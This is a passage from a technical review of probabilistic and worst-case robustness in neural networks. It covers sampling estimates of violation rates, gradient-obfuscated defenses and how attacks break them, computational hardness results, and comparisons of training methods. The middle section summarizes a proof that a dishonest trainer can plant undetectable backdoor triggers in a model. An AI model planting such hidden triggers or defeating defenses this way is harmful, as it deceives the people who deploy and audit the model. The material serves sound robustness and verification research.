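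*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) analyzes a variant that replaces only the worst sample in each round. With two samples and a 1% error rate allowed, testing whether a fraction is below 10⁻¹⁰ takes at most 64 rounds, and testing for 10⁻³⁰ takes 167. Each round uses a fixed number of runs, so the total number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/F, whereas in plain sampling it grows with 1/F.

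These guarantees assume that the random steps spread the samples properly over everything above the current level. If they don't, the samples can gather on a low peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. Tit and colleagues applied their test to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰. It passed nine cases that a complete formal verifier had not certified. The researchers attribute this to the threshold being too high, but that is hard to believe for networks with five inputs. A cube with 10⁻⁵⁰ of a five-dimensional region's volume has sides one ten-billionth as long as the region's, too short for single-precision arithmetic to resolve. It seems more likely that the test's two samples got stuck, or that some of the verifier's cases lie exactly on the boundary.

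*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) gives clearer evidence that the random steps matter. It replaces them with steps that follow the gradient, plus some randomness. For a handwritten-digit network, the new version needed 10 steps per level to reach an estimate that took Webb and colleagues' method at least 500. For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with large numbers of samples and steps, while the gradient-guided versions found violations and estimated their probability.

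### How much of the input does an attack need to control?

Suppose a defense removes 99% of the violating inputs around every image. If an attack still finds one of the remaining 1% for each image, robust accuracy stays at zero and researchers call the defense broken. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) proposed a measure called adversarial sparsity to detect this kind of partial protection. They restrict the attack to a random part of the region around an image and measure how large that part must be for the attack to succeed.

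For a box-shaped region, they consider only the corners, where every input number changes by the full amount up or down. They pick a random corner and put the input numbers in a random order. The attack can then choose the changes to the first m numbers, while the others keep their values from the random corner. Sparsity is the smallest m at which the attack succeeds, averaged over 100 random choices per image. The attack is a version of PGD that resets the fixed numbers after every step.

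For an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, attacks could succeed while controlling an average of 57 of the 3,072 input values, or less than 2%. These values were chosen at random, and the rest contained noise. For networks trained on attacked images, the average was between 202 and 277 on the images that remained vulnerable.

Olivier and Raj also tested several earlier defenses that process an image before it is classified. Strong attacks reduce the accuracy of all of them to 0%. When the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change to the image, sparsity is the angle by which an attack must be able to deviate from a random direction to succeed.

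| Processing | Accuracy without attack | Sparsity, box (numbers) | Sparsity, straight-line distance (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 56.8 | 0.180 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 80.9 | 0.161 |
| Fewer colour levels | 87.8% | 60.1 | 0.178 |
| Smoothing over neighbouring pixels | 74% | 77.7 | 0.147 |
| Fewer colour levels and smoothing | 74.5% | 86.6 | 0.174 |

When changes were limited to a box, attacks needed more of the input to succeed against compression and smoothing, so Olivier and Raj conclude that these defenses remove some violations. None of the defenses helped when changes were limited by straight-line length.

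To relate sparsity to the number of violations, they assume that k violating corners are scattered at random among the box's 2ⁿ corners. Sparsity is then roughly n − log₂ k. Removing 99% of the violations would raise sparsity by fewer than seven numbers, and the increase of 24 for JPEG compression would mean that the number of violations fell by a factor of about 17 million.

I would not take that conversion literally, because violations usually cluster.

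In the average-change example, a random corner has about half its changes positive, and a violation needs more than three quarters of them positive, so the attack must control about 392 of the 784 numbers. Under the scattering assumption, one corner in 10¹¹⁸ would violate the property, but the actual share is about one in 10⁴⁶. Olivier and Raj note that sparsity can mislead when violations concentrate in one part of the region.

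The measured values are also upper limits, because measured sparsity rises whenever the restricted attack misses a violation. Olivier and Raj argue that a defense which merely hides violations from gradient attacks would not raise sparsity, but this holds only if their own attack can find the hidden violations. They took precautions, such as using a version of JPEG compression with usable gradients, but some of the measured increase in sparsity could still come from a less effective search.

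### When the gradient misleads

Suppose the averaging network rounds its output to the nearest hundredth of e. The set of violating inputs barely changes, but the output is now flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero at nearly every input and PGD doesn't move from its starting point. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient without the rounding, then checking the output with it.

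Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many published defenses worked essentially this way, often without their designers intending it. Some used rounding or other operations without a useful gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Of nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven depended on such effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

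One of the nine defenses replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Its designers' attack reduced the network's accuracy to 50% when each pixel could change by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%, or to 1% when each pixel could change by half as much.

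They list several signs of a misleading gradient. Random sampling with 100,000 or more draws may find a violation where a gradient attack found none. A single-step attack may work better than one with many steps, or an attack without access to the gradient may work better than one with it. Enlarging the region may also fail to make attacks more successful. A gradient can be misleading without showing any of these signs, but the signs are easy to check.

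Networks can still look robust because an attack relies on gradients that don't help it find violating inputs. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks trained on voting data were often so confident that rounding errors made their gradients exactly zero. These networks looked robust until the attack maximized a different loss. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against attacks that used a substitute's gradients.

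A search can also fail when the gradient is accurate. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examined four images on which PGD had failed with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but an attack that aims at particular wrong labels had succeeded. The loss surface around these images was fairly smooth, but much of it sloped toward somewhere other than the violation.

### Violations with no slope leading to them

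Multi-level splitting can get past some misleading gradients because it uses only the score, but both it and PGD fail if the score doesn't rise on the way to a violation. For example, a network's output might be constant and acceptable unless 64 particular inputs all change in one particular combination of directions. The violation fraction is then 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. This is much larger than the 10⁻¹⁴¹ in the averaging network, yet the violations are far harder to find. The gradient is zero, and all the samples in multi-level splitting have the same score, so there is no best tenth to keep, and a search that only runs the network can do no better than guess.

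Someone who could read the weights of such a simple network would probably spot the combination. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that even reading the weights can fail when someone has hidden a trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can produce a network in which every input has a violating input nearby. Someone with a secret key can easily find that nearby input, but without the key no efficient algorithm can find any input on which the altered network behaves differently from the original. For certain simple kinds of network, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can tell an altered network from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. Triggering inputs must make up a vanishingly small share of the ordinary data, since otherwise a plain accuracy test would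 reveal them.

This also limits what a fast checker can prove. Suppose an honest training method always produces networks with no violating inputs, and a dishonest trainer can produce altered versions that have violating inputs but that no efficient test can distinguish from the originals. A checker that never passes a network with violating inputs must reject the altered versions. If the checker is efficient, it must also reject the original networks almost always, because it cannot tell the two apart. A slow, exhaustive verification could still separate them.

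The theorem rules out any general argument that a good enough search would have found a violation if one existed. It concerns deliberate tampering, and does not show that ordinary training creates triggers of this kind.

A failed attack can be evidence that a region contains no violation, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the attack finds violations that exist. Tit and colleagues therefore went a little too far when they wrote in 2021 that a failed attack "says nothing about the property". Suppose that before the attack there is a 90% chance that the region contains a violation. If the attack would find an existing violation 99% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to about 8%. If it would succeed only half the time, the chance is still 82%. A high success rate is a reasonable assumption for the small collision network, where splitting found violations of all 172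 properties that had any. For a new defense the success rate is usually a guess, and seven of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined had already survived their designers' own attacks. Against a well-hidden trigger the success rate is practically zero, so the chance of a violation stays at about 90% however long the search runs.

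## What does a bound on the fraction rule out?

"Violations are rare" can mean that someone has proved the violation fraction is exactly zero, has proved it is at most some number, such as one in a million, or has drawn N random inputs and found no violations. A fraction of exactly zero rules out every violation, apart from a few odd cases. An upper bound above zero allows violations, though it can limit how bad they are if the network has few inputs and its output changes slowly. A sample with no violations supports an upper bound above zero, but only with a stated confidence.

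### A fraction of exactly zero

If a network's score s(x) is continuous, a violating fraction of exactly zero implies that no input has a positive score. If some input did violate the property, with a score d > 0, continuity means the score would change by less than d within some distance of it, so every input that close would also have a positive score. These inputs would fill some volume, even at a corner of an n-dimensional box, where only 1/2ⁿ of a small ball around the corner lies inside the region. The fraction would therefore be above zero.

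Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove the version for classifiers in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. If a continuous network scores one label strictly above all the others at some input, it gives the same label to every input within some distance of it. An adversarial input whose wrong label scores strictly highest therefore always has other adversarial inputs around it.

A fraction of zero rules out strict violations but not ties, where the score is exactly zero, which Webb and colleagues also count as violations. Suppose the property in the average-change example required the average to stay below e, instead of at most e/2. The only input in the box that reaches e is the one with every change at its maximum, and a single point has no volume, so the fraction is zero even though the property is false. Raising the limit by any amount removes such an exception.

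Continuity matters more. A network that adds two step functions of one input, one on from 0.5 upward and the other on from 0.5 downward, can misbehave badly at 0.5 and nowhere else, because both are on only at that point. Most networks contain no such steps. The distribution also has to give some probability to every part of the region that has volume. The camera with a drifting exposure changes all pixels together, so its distribution gives zero probability to violations anywhere else.

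On a computer, the region contains a finite number of inputs, so a violating fraction of exactly zero means that none of them is a violation. But the fraction for a single violating input is hard to distinguish from zero. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can take 17 values, one violating image is about 10⁻⁹⁶⁵ of all possible images.

No measurement can distinguish a small enough violation fraction from zero, so showing that it is exactly zero requires a proof. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a method that can supply one. It splits the input region into boxes and computes limits on the score within each box. These limits can show that a box contains no violations or only violations, and the method splits any undecided boxes again. At any stage, the total probability of the all-violating boxes is a lower bound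 on the violation fraction, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. These bounds are certain apart from rounding errors, which the paper leaves aside.

The upper bound reaches zero when no undecided or violating box remains, and the result is then an ordinary worst-case proof. If the worst score in the region is below zero, enough splitting will bring the bound to zero. If the worst score is exactly zero, the boxes around the inputs with that score can stay undecided forever while the upper bound approaches zero. An upper bound of 10⁻⁶ from this method is more informative than the number alone, because the method also lists the boxes where any violation must be. The computation required limits the method to small problems. On a new benchmark with between one and eight inputs, the program settled seven of eight cases within an hour on a desktop computer.

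A statistical bound can leave it unclear whether a network has any violations, even when a formal proof can settle this quickly. Marzari and colleagues calculated intervals for the violation fractions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with at least 99% confidence. For network 3_3, the interval was 0% to 2.54% after about four hours. They had listed this network among the 34 that break the property, but a formal verifier they ran separately proved in 74 seconds that it has no violations.

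More computing time at the same settings would hardly have lowered the upper bound on violations. The method calculates this bound by making 350 estimates of the share of non-violating inputs, lowering each by about 1.4% as a safety factor, and keeping the lowest. The upper bound will therefore almost never fall below 1.4%, even for a flawless network.

### How bad can a rare violation be?

If the fraction is small but above zero, bounding how far the output can pass its limit also requires the Lipschitz constant L, defined here so that the score changes by at most L·r when no input number changes by more than r. Suppose the region is a box with sides of length 2e that contains at least one good input. Let d be the depth of the worst violation, which is the amount by which its score exceeds zero.

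1. Any input that differs from the worst one by less than d/L in every coordinate still has a positive score, so it also violates the property.
2. In each coordinate, these inputs cover a stretch of at least d/L inside the box. The stretch is this short only if the worst input lies at the edge.
3. That stretch is at least a share d/(2Le) of the side. Multiplying the shares for all n coordinates gives

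F ≥ (d/(2Le))ⁿ, or equivalently d ≤ 2Le · F^(1/n).

The score can change by at most 2Le between any two inputs in the box. The table shows the greatest possible depth as a percentage of 2Le.

| Number of inputs | F at most 10⁻³ | F at most 10⁻⁶ | F at most 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 784 | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| 3,072 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

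With 784 inputs, a cube that fills a millionth of the region has sides about 98% as long as the region's. A violation can therefore deepen slowly across almost the full width of the region in every coordinate and still occupy almost no volume. Halving the greatest possible depth would require bounding the fraction at 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

No tighter bound follows from L alone. Suppose the score is d at one corner of the box and falls by L for each unit of the largest coordinate difference from that corner. The violating inputs then form a cube with sides of exactly d/L, and an ordinary network can compute this score. Most networks are less extreme than this one. In the average-change example, L is 1, so 2Le is 2e, and the worst input exceeds the limit by a depth of 0.5e. With five inputs, the fraction of 2.5% implies that the depth is at most 0.96e, about twice the true value. With 784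 inputs, even the true fraction of 10⁻¹⁴¹ implies only that it is at most 1.3e.

A bound on the fraction can be useful for a controller with few inputs. Suppose a network steers a vehicle using five sensor readings, and its steering angle can change by at most 40 degrees across the region. A proof that at most one input in a million violates a limit on the angle then also proves that the angle never exceeds the limit by more than 2.5 degrees. With 784 readings instead of five, the same proof would allow an excess of 39 degrees.

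This depends on having a good value for L. If the best proved value is 100 times too large, the 2.5 degrees become 250, and with five inputs the fraction would have to be 10¹⁰ times smaller to bring the bound back down. A bound on depth is also useful only where the depth of a violation matters. An angle slightly over its limit may be harmless, but a classifier that scores a wrong label slightly above the right one still gives the wrong label. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but they choose among five pieces of advice, so a small violation in their scores can still produce the wrong advice. Both problems apply to image classifiers, and a bound of one in a million rules out almost nothing about the worst image.

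*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) gives a more general form of the limit for designs that have to work under uncertain conditions, and it also allows distributions other than the uniform one. If every ball of radius r around a point of the region has probability at least g(r), a violation fraction of F limits the depth to L·g⁻¹(F). For the uniform distribution on a box, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, g(r) is (r/2e)ⁿ, which gives the formula above. If a distribution assigns zero probability to part of the region, no positive g(r) exists for small balls, and the limit no longer applies.

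### What clean samples prove

If a share F of inputs violates the property, the probability that N independent draws all miss it is (1 − F)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for F gives

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true fraction were above 3/N, a clean run of N draws would happen less than 5% of the time. Ten thousand clean draws give an upper bound of 0.03%, and a million give 3 in a million. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

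The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not how likely this particular network is to be safe. It applies to one region at a time. An engineer who checks 500 regions and wants 95% confidence in all 500 bounds together needs a bound of about 9.2/N for each region instead of 3/N. The draws must come from the distribution the claim is about, which may not match the inputs in use.

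The rule above also requires the network to be fixed before the inputs are drawn. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a formula for convex design problems, which have no misleading local optima, where the designer picks the best design that satisfies N sampled conditions. With one adjustable number in the design, the formula reduces to the rule above. With two, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/N because the design has been fitted to the sample. The formula does not cover neural-network training, but the same problem arises there, so an engineer who retrains a network on the violations found in one sample needs a new sample to bound the fraction.

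One of their examples shows how a design can satisfy every sampled condition and still fail. The task is to choose the largest number that does not exceed any value between 0 and 1, so the right answer is 0. A designer who sees only N random values will choose the smallest of them, which is above 0 with probability 1, however large N is. If the values are uniformly distributed, the error averages only 1/(N + 1). In one dimension, a rare violation is also a small one when L is moderate.

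The number of draws needed to rule out deep violations this way grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With n inputs, a violation deeper than a tenth of 2Le occupies at least 10⁻ⁿ of the region. Excluding one with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 draws without a violation for a network with five inputs, 30 billion for one with ten, and 3 × 10⁷⁸⁴ for one with 784. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues find the same exponential growth and consider it inherent in the approach.

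A sample with no violations can also give a correct bound on the fraction of violating inputs while telling us little about whether any exist. Webb and colleagues missed the violations of eight car-collision properties with 10 billion draws. Those draws give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the violating fraction for each property, which is compatible with the missed violations.

### An estimate of zero

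Multi-level splitting can return zero even when violations exist. If a property has no violations, the levels never reach zero and the basic algorithm runs forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. The estimate can only fall as the run continues, so any later answer would also be below the threshold. But the estimate can be too low if the samples have missed the regions that lead to violations.

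Of the two possible answers, an estimate above zero is the stronger, because the algorithm must have found a violating input to report it, and anyone can check that input by running the network. For 50 images of handwritten digits, Webb and colleagues compared the share with an estimate at the threshold to the share that a separate method could prove had no violations. The true share of robust images must lie between the two, because the separate method may fail to prove that a robust image is robust, and an image with very rare violations can still have an estimate at the threshold.

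Even if someone proved that the true fraction was below the threshold of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, the depth limit for a 784-pixel image would still be 73% of 2Le.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

It would be convenient to compute the fraction exactly and skip the estimates. The difficulty depends on the question.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does any input violate the property? | NP-complete |
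| Is the fraction above a given threshold? | PP-complete |
| Exactly how many inputs violate it? | #P-complete |
| What is the fraction, to within one percentage point? | About 18,400 random draws for 95% confidence |
| What is the fraction, to within 10% of its own value? | At least as hard as the first question |

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a quick check can confirm a proposed solution. Here, the solution is a violating input, which one run of the network can confirm. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions, and PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of the candidates are solutions. A problem is "complete" if it is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. No known algorithm solves any of these complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

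The proofs translate logic into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network can compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

which is 0 if the clause fails and 1 otherwise. Adding the results for all the clauses gives the number satisfied. Now let the property require this number to be less than the total. A violating input is then exactly a choice that satisfies the formula, so finding a violation solves 3-SAT.

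Marzari and colleagues take this construction from a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues and observe that when every input is 0 or 1, the formula's solutions match the violating inputs one to one. Counting violations is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. In their experiments, an exact counter needed more than three hours for each of three networks with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs. Boetius and colleagues point out that a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable in practice, as with the bounds they compute by careful splitting.

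*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a violation is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. The proof encodes all the truth values in that one number as base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Many narrow layers then extract the digits one at a time and check each clause. With three neurons per layer, counting violations is #P-complete over the 2ⁿ numbers that encode n truth values, but whether this also holds over the whole interval is an open question.

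The difficulty in this construction comes from the Lipschitz constant L, which grows exponentially with the number of variables times the number of clauses. If L were moderate, running a one-input network at about Le/d evenly spaced points would find every violation deeper than d. With an enormous L, even a one-input network can have deep violations in a tiny part of the interval, so the favourable figures for five inputs also require a moderate L.

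Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether the fraction exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as finding a violation. Sampling measures fractions well, but the hard cases lie extremely close to the threshold. If each input consists of 100 bits, a network might violate the property on exactly half of the possible inputs or on one more than half. These fractions differ by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and sampling would need around 10⁶⁰ draws to tell them apart. An engineer who wants to know whether the fraction is above 1% rarely cares about such a small difference.

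Huang and colleagues therefore offer a sampling test that lets the user set the chance of accepting a network that is too unreliable. However, their printed formula mistakenly uses the variance of a single draw, p(1 − p), instead of the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). With a tolerance of 1% and an intended error rate of 5%, the printed version would accept a network exactly at the limit more than 40% of the time.

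Sampling works well for estimating the fraction of violating inputs to within a fixed margin, or additive error, such as one percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.84/t² draws are enough to estimate the fraction to within ±t with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size or the number of inputs. But if the true fraction is 10⁻²⁰, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, which is well within a margin of one percentage point.

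An estimate with a relative error of at most 10% is off by no more than 10% of the true fraction, so it must be zero if the fraction is zero and above zero otherwise. Any method that guarantees such an estimate therefore also determines whether a violation exists, which is NP-hard. Guaranteeing an estimate within 50%, or within any factor, is NP-hard for the same reason. Allowing a randomized method that occasionally fails doesn't avoid the problem, because if such a method ran in polynomial time, every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm.

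*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar result for the number of linear pieces in a network's function, rather than violations. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of less than 2ⁿ + 1 of the true number would be enough to decide whether a formula has a solution.

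Sampling can rule out violations if the fraction is known to be either zero or at least some minimum, such as 10⁻⁶. Three million random inputs without a violation would then exclude violations with 95% confidence. A Lipschitz constant provides such a minimum for violations that exceed the safety limit by a given margin, but it is useful only when the network has few input variables. Without a minimum, relying on multi-level splitting to estimate very small fractions accurately requires assumptions about the particular network, such as that a score rises as inputs get closer to a violation.

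## Does lowering the violation fraction make a network robust in the worst case?

Training a network to lower its violation fraction does almost nothing for its worst-case robustness, but training for worst-case robustness usually lowers the fraction too. Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly on image classifiers, where each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its range.

### What each method minimizes

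Ordinary training makes a network's loss small on a set of unmodified labelled images. Noise training adds a new random change to an image each time it is used, which takes almost no extra computation. Adversarial training runs a gradient attack on each image, using the network's current weights, and trains on the result. The aim is to minimize the largest loss in the region around each image.

Robey and colleagues proposed a method between noise training and adversarial training. They want to lower u, the worst loss outside an ignored share ρ of the region. Since u is hard to minimize directly, they minimize the average loss within the worst share ρ, which is known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This average is never below u, so making it small makes u small too. It can be written as

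CVaR = minimum over α of { α + E[ max(0, loss − α) ] / ρ },

where E is the average over random changes. For each image, the algorithm draws some random changes, adjusts α for a few steps, and then updates the weights using only the changes whose loss exceeds α. With ρ = 1 this is noise training, and as ρ approaches zero the target approaches the largest loss in the region.

In practice the method stays far from the largest loss because it can use only the changes it has drawn, 20 per image in the original experiments. In the average-change example with 784 inputs, the worst of 20 random changes typically gives an output of about 0.04e, compared with e for the worst change in the region.

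### The PRBench comparison

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks, which covered seven image datasets and ten architectures. They attacked each network in several ways and applied 100 random changes to each test image at several radii. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The smallest radius, 0.03, is the 8/255 used in training. Logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training when the network's scores for the original and attacked images differ.

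| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Harmless random changes, radius 0.03 | Harmless random changes, radius 0.12 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| Noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Worst share (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial with logit pairing | 73.98% | 99.27% | 93.24% | 48.41% |

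The percentages have different denominators. The figures for random changes cover only images that the network labels correctly when unchanged, while robust accuracy, measured here with AutoAttack, covers all test images. If robust accuracy covered only the correctly labelled images, the adversarially trained network would score 55% instead of 46%.

Noise training cut the violation fraction from 2.36% to 0.88%, but an attack could still change the label of every image. Adversarial training cut it to 0.37%, only about half a percentage point lower than noise training, yet the attack failed on nearly half of all test images. Logit pairing had the highest robust accuracy in the table, even though its violation fraction of 0.73% was very close to that of noise training.

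Larger networks show the same pattern. For ViT-B, a pretrained image transformer with 86 million weights, 99.51% of random changes were harmless after noise training and 99.70% after adversarial training, while robust accuracy was 0% and 42.62%, respectively. For ViT-L, an even larger transformer, 99.3% of random changes were harmless after ordinary training alone, a higher share than for the noise-trained ResNet-18, but robust accuracy was also 0%.

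Averaging over many images hides which images have the violations. In the noise-trained ResNet-18, 94.9% of the correctly labelled images had at most one failure in 100 random changes, yet an attack could find a violating input for every one of them. A hundred draws is a coarse test for a single image, since an image with a violation fraction of 3% would have at most one failure about one time in five. In the adversarially trained network, images that withstand AutoAttack probably contribute almost no random failures, so nearly all of the 0.37% average violation fraction must come from the 45% of correctly labelled images on which AutoAttack succeeds. The average on those images is then about 0.8%, roughly the same as the noise-trained network's average over all of its images.

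The ResNet-18s differ more clearly under noise well beyond the training radius. At radius 0.12, the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks are 24 points apart. But a good score at that radius does not imply worst-case robustness, as 88.07% of changes there were still harmless to the ViT-L with ordinary training.

The worst-share method also failed to make networks robust in the worst case. Its ResNet-18 kept 41.79% accuracy against PGD with 10 steps and 33.45% with 20 steps, but 0% against the C&W attack, which uses the differences between the network's label scores. This suggests that PGD followed a misleading gradient. Robey and colleagues reported that lowering ρ improves accuracy under attack, but they tested this with PGD, so some of the improvement may not be real. In their main CIFAR-10 results, the method gave no protection even against PGD, with 0.71% accuracy compared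 with 1.25% for ordinary training.

### Why the benefit runs mostly one way

The inequality that Wang and colleagues proved gives a network's probabilistic score a lower bound that rises with its worst-case score. A probabilistic score below 100% implies no such bound on the worst-case score.

In the average-change example with 784 inputs, a limit of 0.10e on the average change keeps violations to one in a million, but removing them all takes a limit of e. Training on noise therefore finds few errors to correct once the boundary is a tenth of the distance from the original image that worst-case robustness requires. Adversarial training keeps finding errors until the boundary reaches the full distance, about 48 standard deviations of the average change under noise. Real boundaries are less regular, and adversarial training does not remove every violation on CIFAR-10, but even partial success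 moves the boundary much farther than training on noise requires.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The ResNet-18 misclassified 16% of unchanged images after adversarial training and 6% after noise training. The figures for random changes exclude these errors, so multiplying those figures by the accuracy on unchanged images gives a rough estimate of how often each network is right on a noisy image. The estimate ignores the few images that a network misclassifies when unchanged but classifies correctly with noise.

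| Radius of noise | Trained on uniform noise | Trained on Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93.3% | 92.8% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 85.6% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 77.5% | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.12 | 66.4% | 79.6% | 79.5% |

At the training radius, noise training scores almost ten points higher than adversarial training. Uniform noise training falls behind adversarial training at a radius between 0.08 and 0.10, but Gaussian noise training stays ahead until it and adversarial training are nearly equal at 0.12. The PRBench paper concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods. That is a fair reading for images the network already classifies correctly. But for a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker, the noise-trained network would make fewer mistakes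 overall.

Robey and colleagues prove in a simple case that the downside can be unavoidable. They take two classes of points, each normally distributed around its own centre in n dimensions, and allow each point to move a straight-line distance of up to e. The best linear classifier that tolerates violations in a share ρ of these changes behaves as if each centre were closer to the other by a distance v. Here v is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius e at which a flat cut leaves a share ρ of the ball beyond it.

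If ρ is zero, v equals e, and the loss of accuracy remains no matter how many dimensions there are. For any fixed ρ above zero, v and the loss of accuracy both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image and ρ = 1%, v is only about 0.04e. Tolerating 99% of random changes is therefore easy, but it provides very little protection, because an image can meet the 1% tolerance with a violation just 4% of the permitted distance away.

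The cause of the trade-off is less clear for neural networks. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) call the trade-off inherent to adversarial training, but they dispute the common explanation that networks have not learned the hardest attacked images well enough.

### Learning from fewer examples

Probabilistic training may also need less data. Robey and colleagues construct sets of classifiers for which the number of examples needed for worst-case learning grows with log(1/ρ), while learning that ignores a fraction ρ of the changes needs no more examples than ordinary learning. The advantage grows without limit as ρ shrinks, though slowly. This result shows that such cases exist, but it is little help in estimating how many images are needed to train a practical network such as a ResNet-18.

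PRBench provides more direct evidence by measuring how much better each ResNet-18 scored on training images than on test images under random changes. At radius 0.03, the gap was 3.90 points for worst-share training, 4.83 for noise training, 6.24 for ordinary training and 11.40 for adversarial training. These gaps must include images that the network gets wrong even without any change, because a test score of 99.63% is too high for an 11-point gap, so they partly reflect ordinary overfitting. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the gap for adversarial training was 25 points.

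Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Their upper bound on the gap for adversarial training contains a term that grows with the attack radius and does not vanish as the training set grows. The bound for worst-share training has no such term. This difference fits the measurements, although a larger upper bound does not prove a larger gap.

### A disputed six-point gain

Robey and colleagues reported that worst-share training beat every other method on CIFAR-10 by more than six percentage points, measured by the share of test images with a violation fraction of at most 1%. But their table shows a gain of 5.65 points, with 88.55% for their method and 82.90% for the best rival, a form of adversarial training.

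The PRBench researchers objected that this measure includes images the network mislabels even when they are unaltered, so they restricted it to correctly labelled images. On the restricted measure, worst-share training scored 92.56%, behind noise training at 94.90% and adversarial training at 98.01%.

Changing the denominator alone reverses the original result. Dividing the scores that Robey and colleagues published by each network's accuracy on unchanged images gives about 94% for their method and 98% for the best rival. The PRBench researchers justify the change by arguing that a network should get no credit for being consistently wrong. But the original definition already requires the correct label, and every score in the CIFAR-10 table is below the same network's accuracy on unchanged images, so there is no sign that the scores counted consistently wrong answers.

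I think both measures are legitimate. The original shows how often a network is reliable on a noisy image, and the corrected version shows how much the noise adds to the errors the network already makes.

The denominator explains only part of the difference between PRBench and the original experiments. Even with all test images counted, the PRBench figures imply about 89% for noise training and 83% for worst-share training, whereas noise training was no better than ordinary training in the original experiments. The PRBench results also don't support the claim that worst-share training takes much less computation than adversarial training. One pass through the training data took 61 seconds for worst-share training, 30 for adversarial training and 3 for noise training.

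### Searching for the widest violation

Noise training and worst-share training both rely on random draws, which rarely reach the worst changes to an input. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues for keeping adversarial training's deliberate search but changing its goal. Adversarial training looks for the highest peak in the loss, but the widest peak should matter more for the violation fraction. The proposed search therefore looks for the violating input with the largest neighbourhood in which every input also violates. Training on that input should correct many of its neighbours too.

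Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, turned this idea into a training method called AT-PR. It runs PGD from several starting points, estimates how far the violations extend around each result, and trains on the result where they extend farthest. In their tests on 38 networks, AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training did.

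In PRBench, AT-PR had a small advantage over adversarial training against random changes. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 99.68% of random changes were harmless with AT-PR, compared with 99.63% with adversarial training. AT-PR also had higher accuracy on unchanged images (86.35% versus 83.83%), but its robust accuracy was lower (44.01% versus 46.34%), and each pass through the data took more than five times as long.

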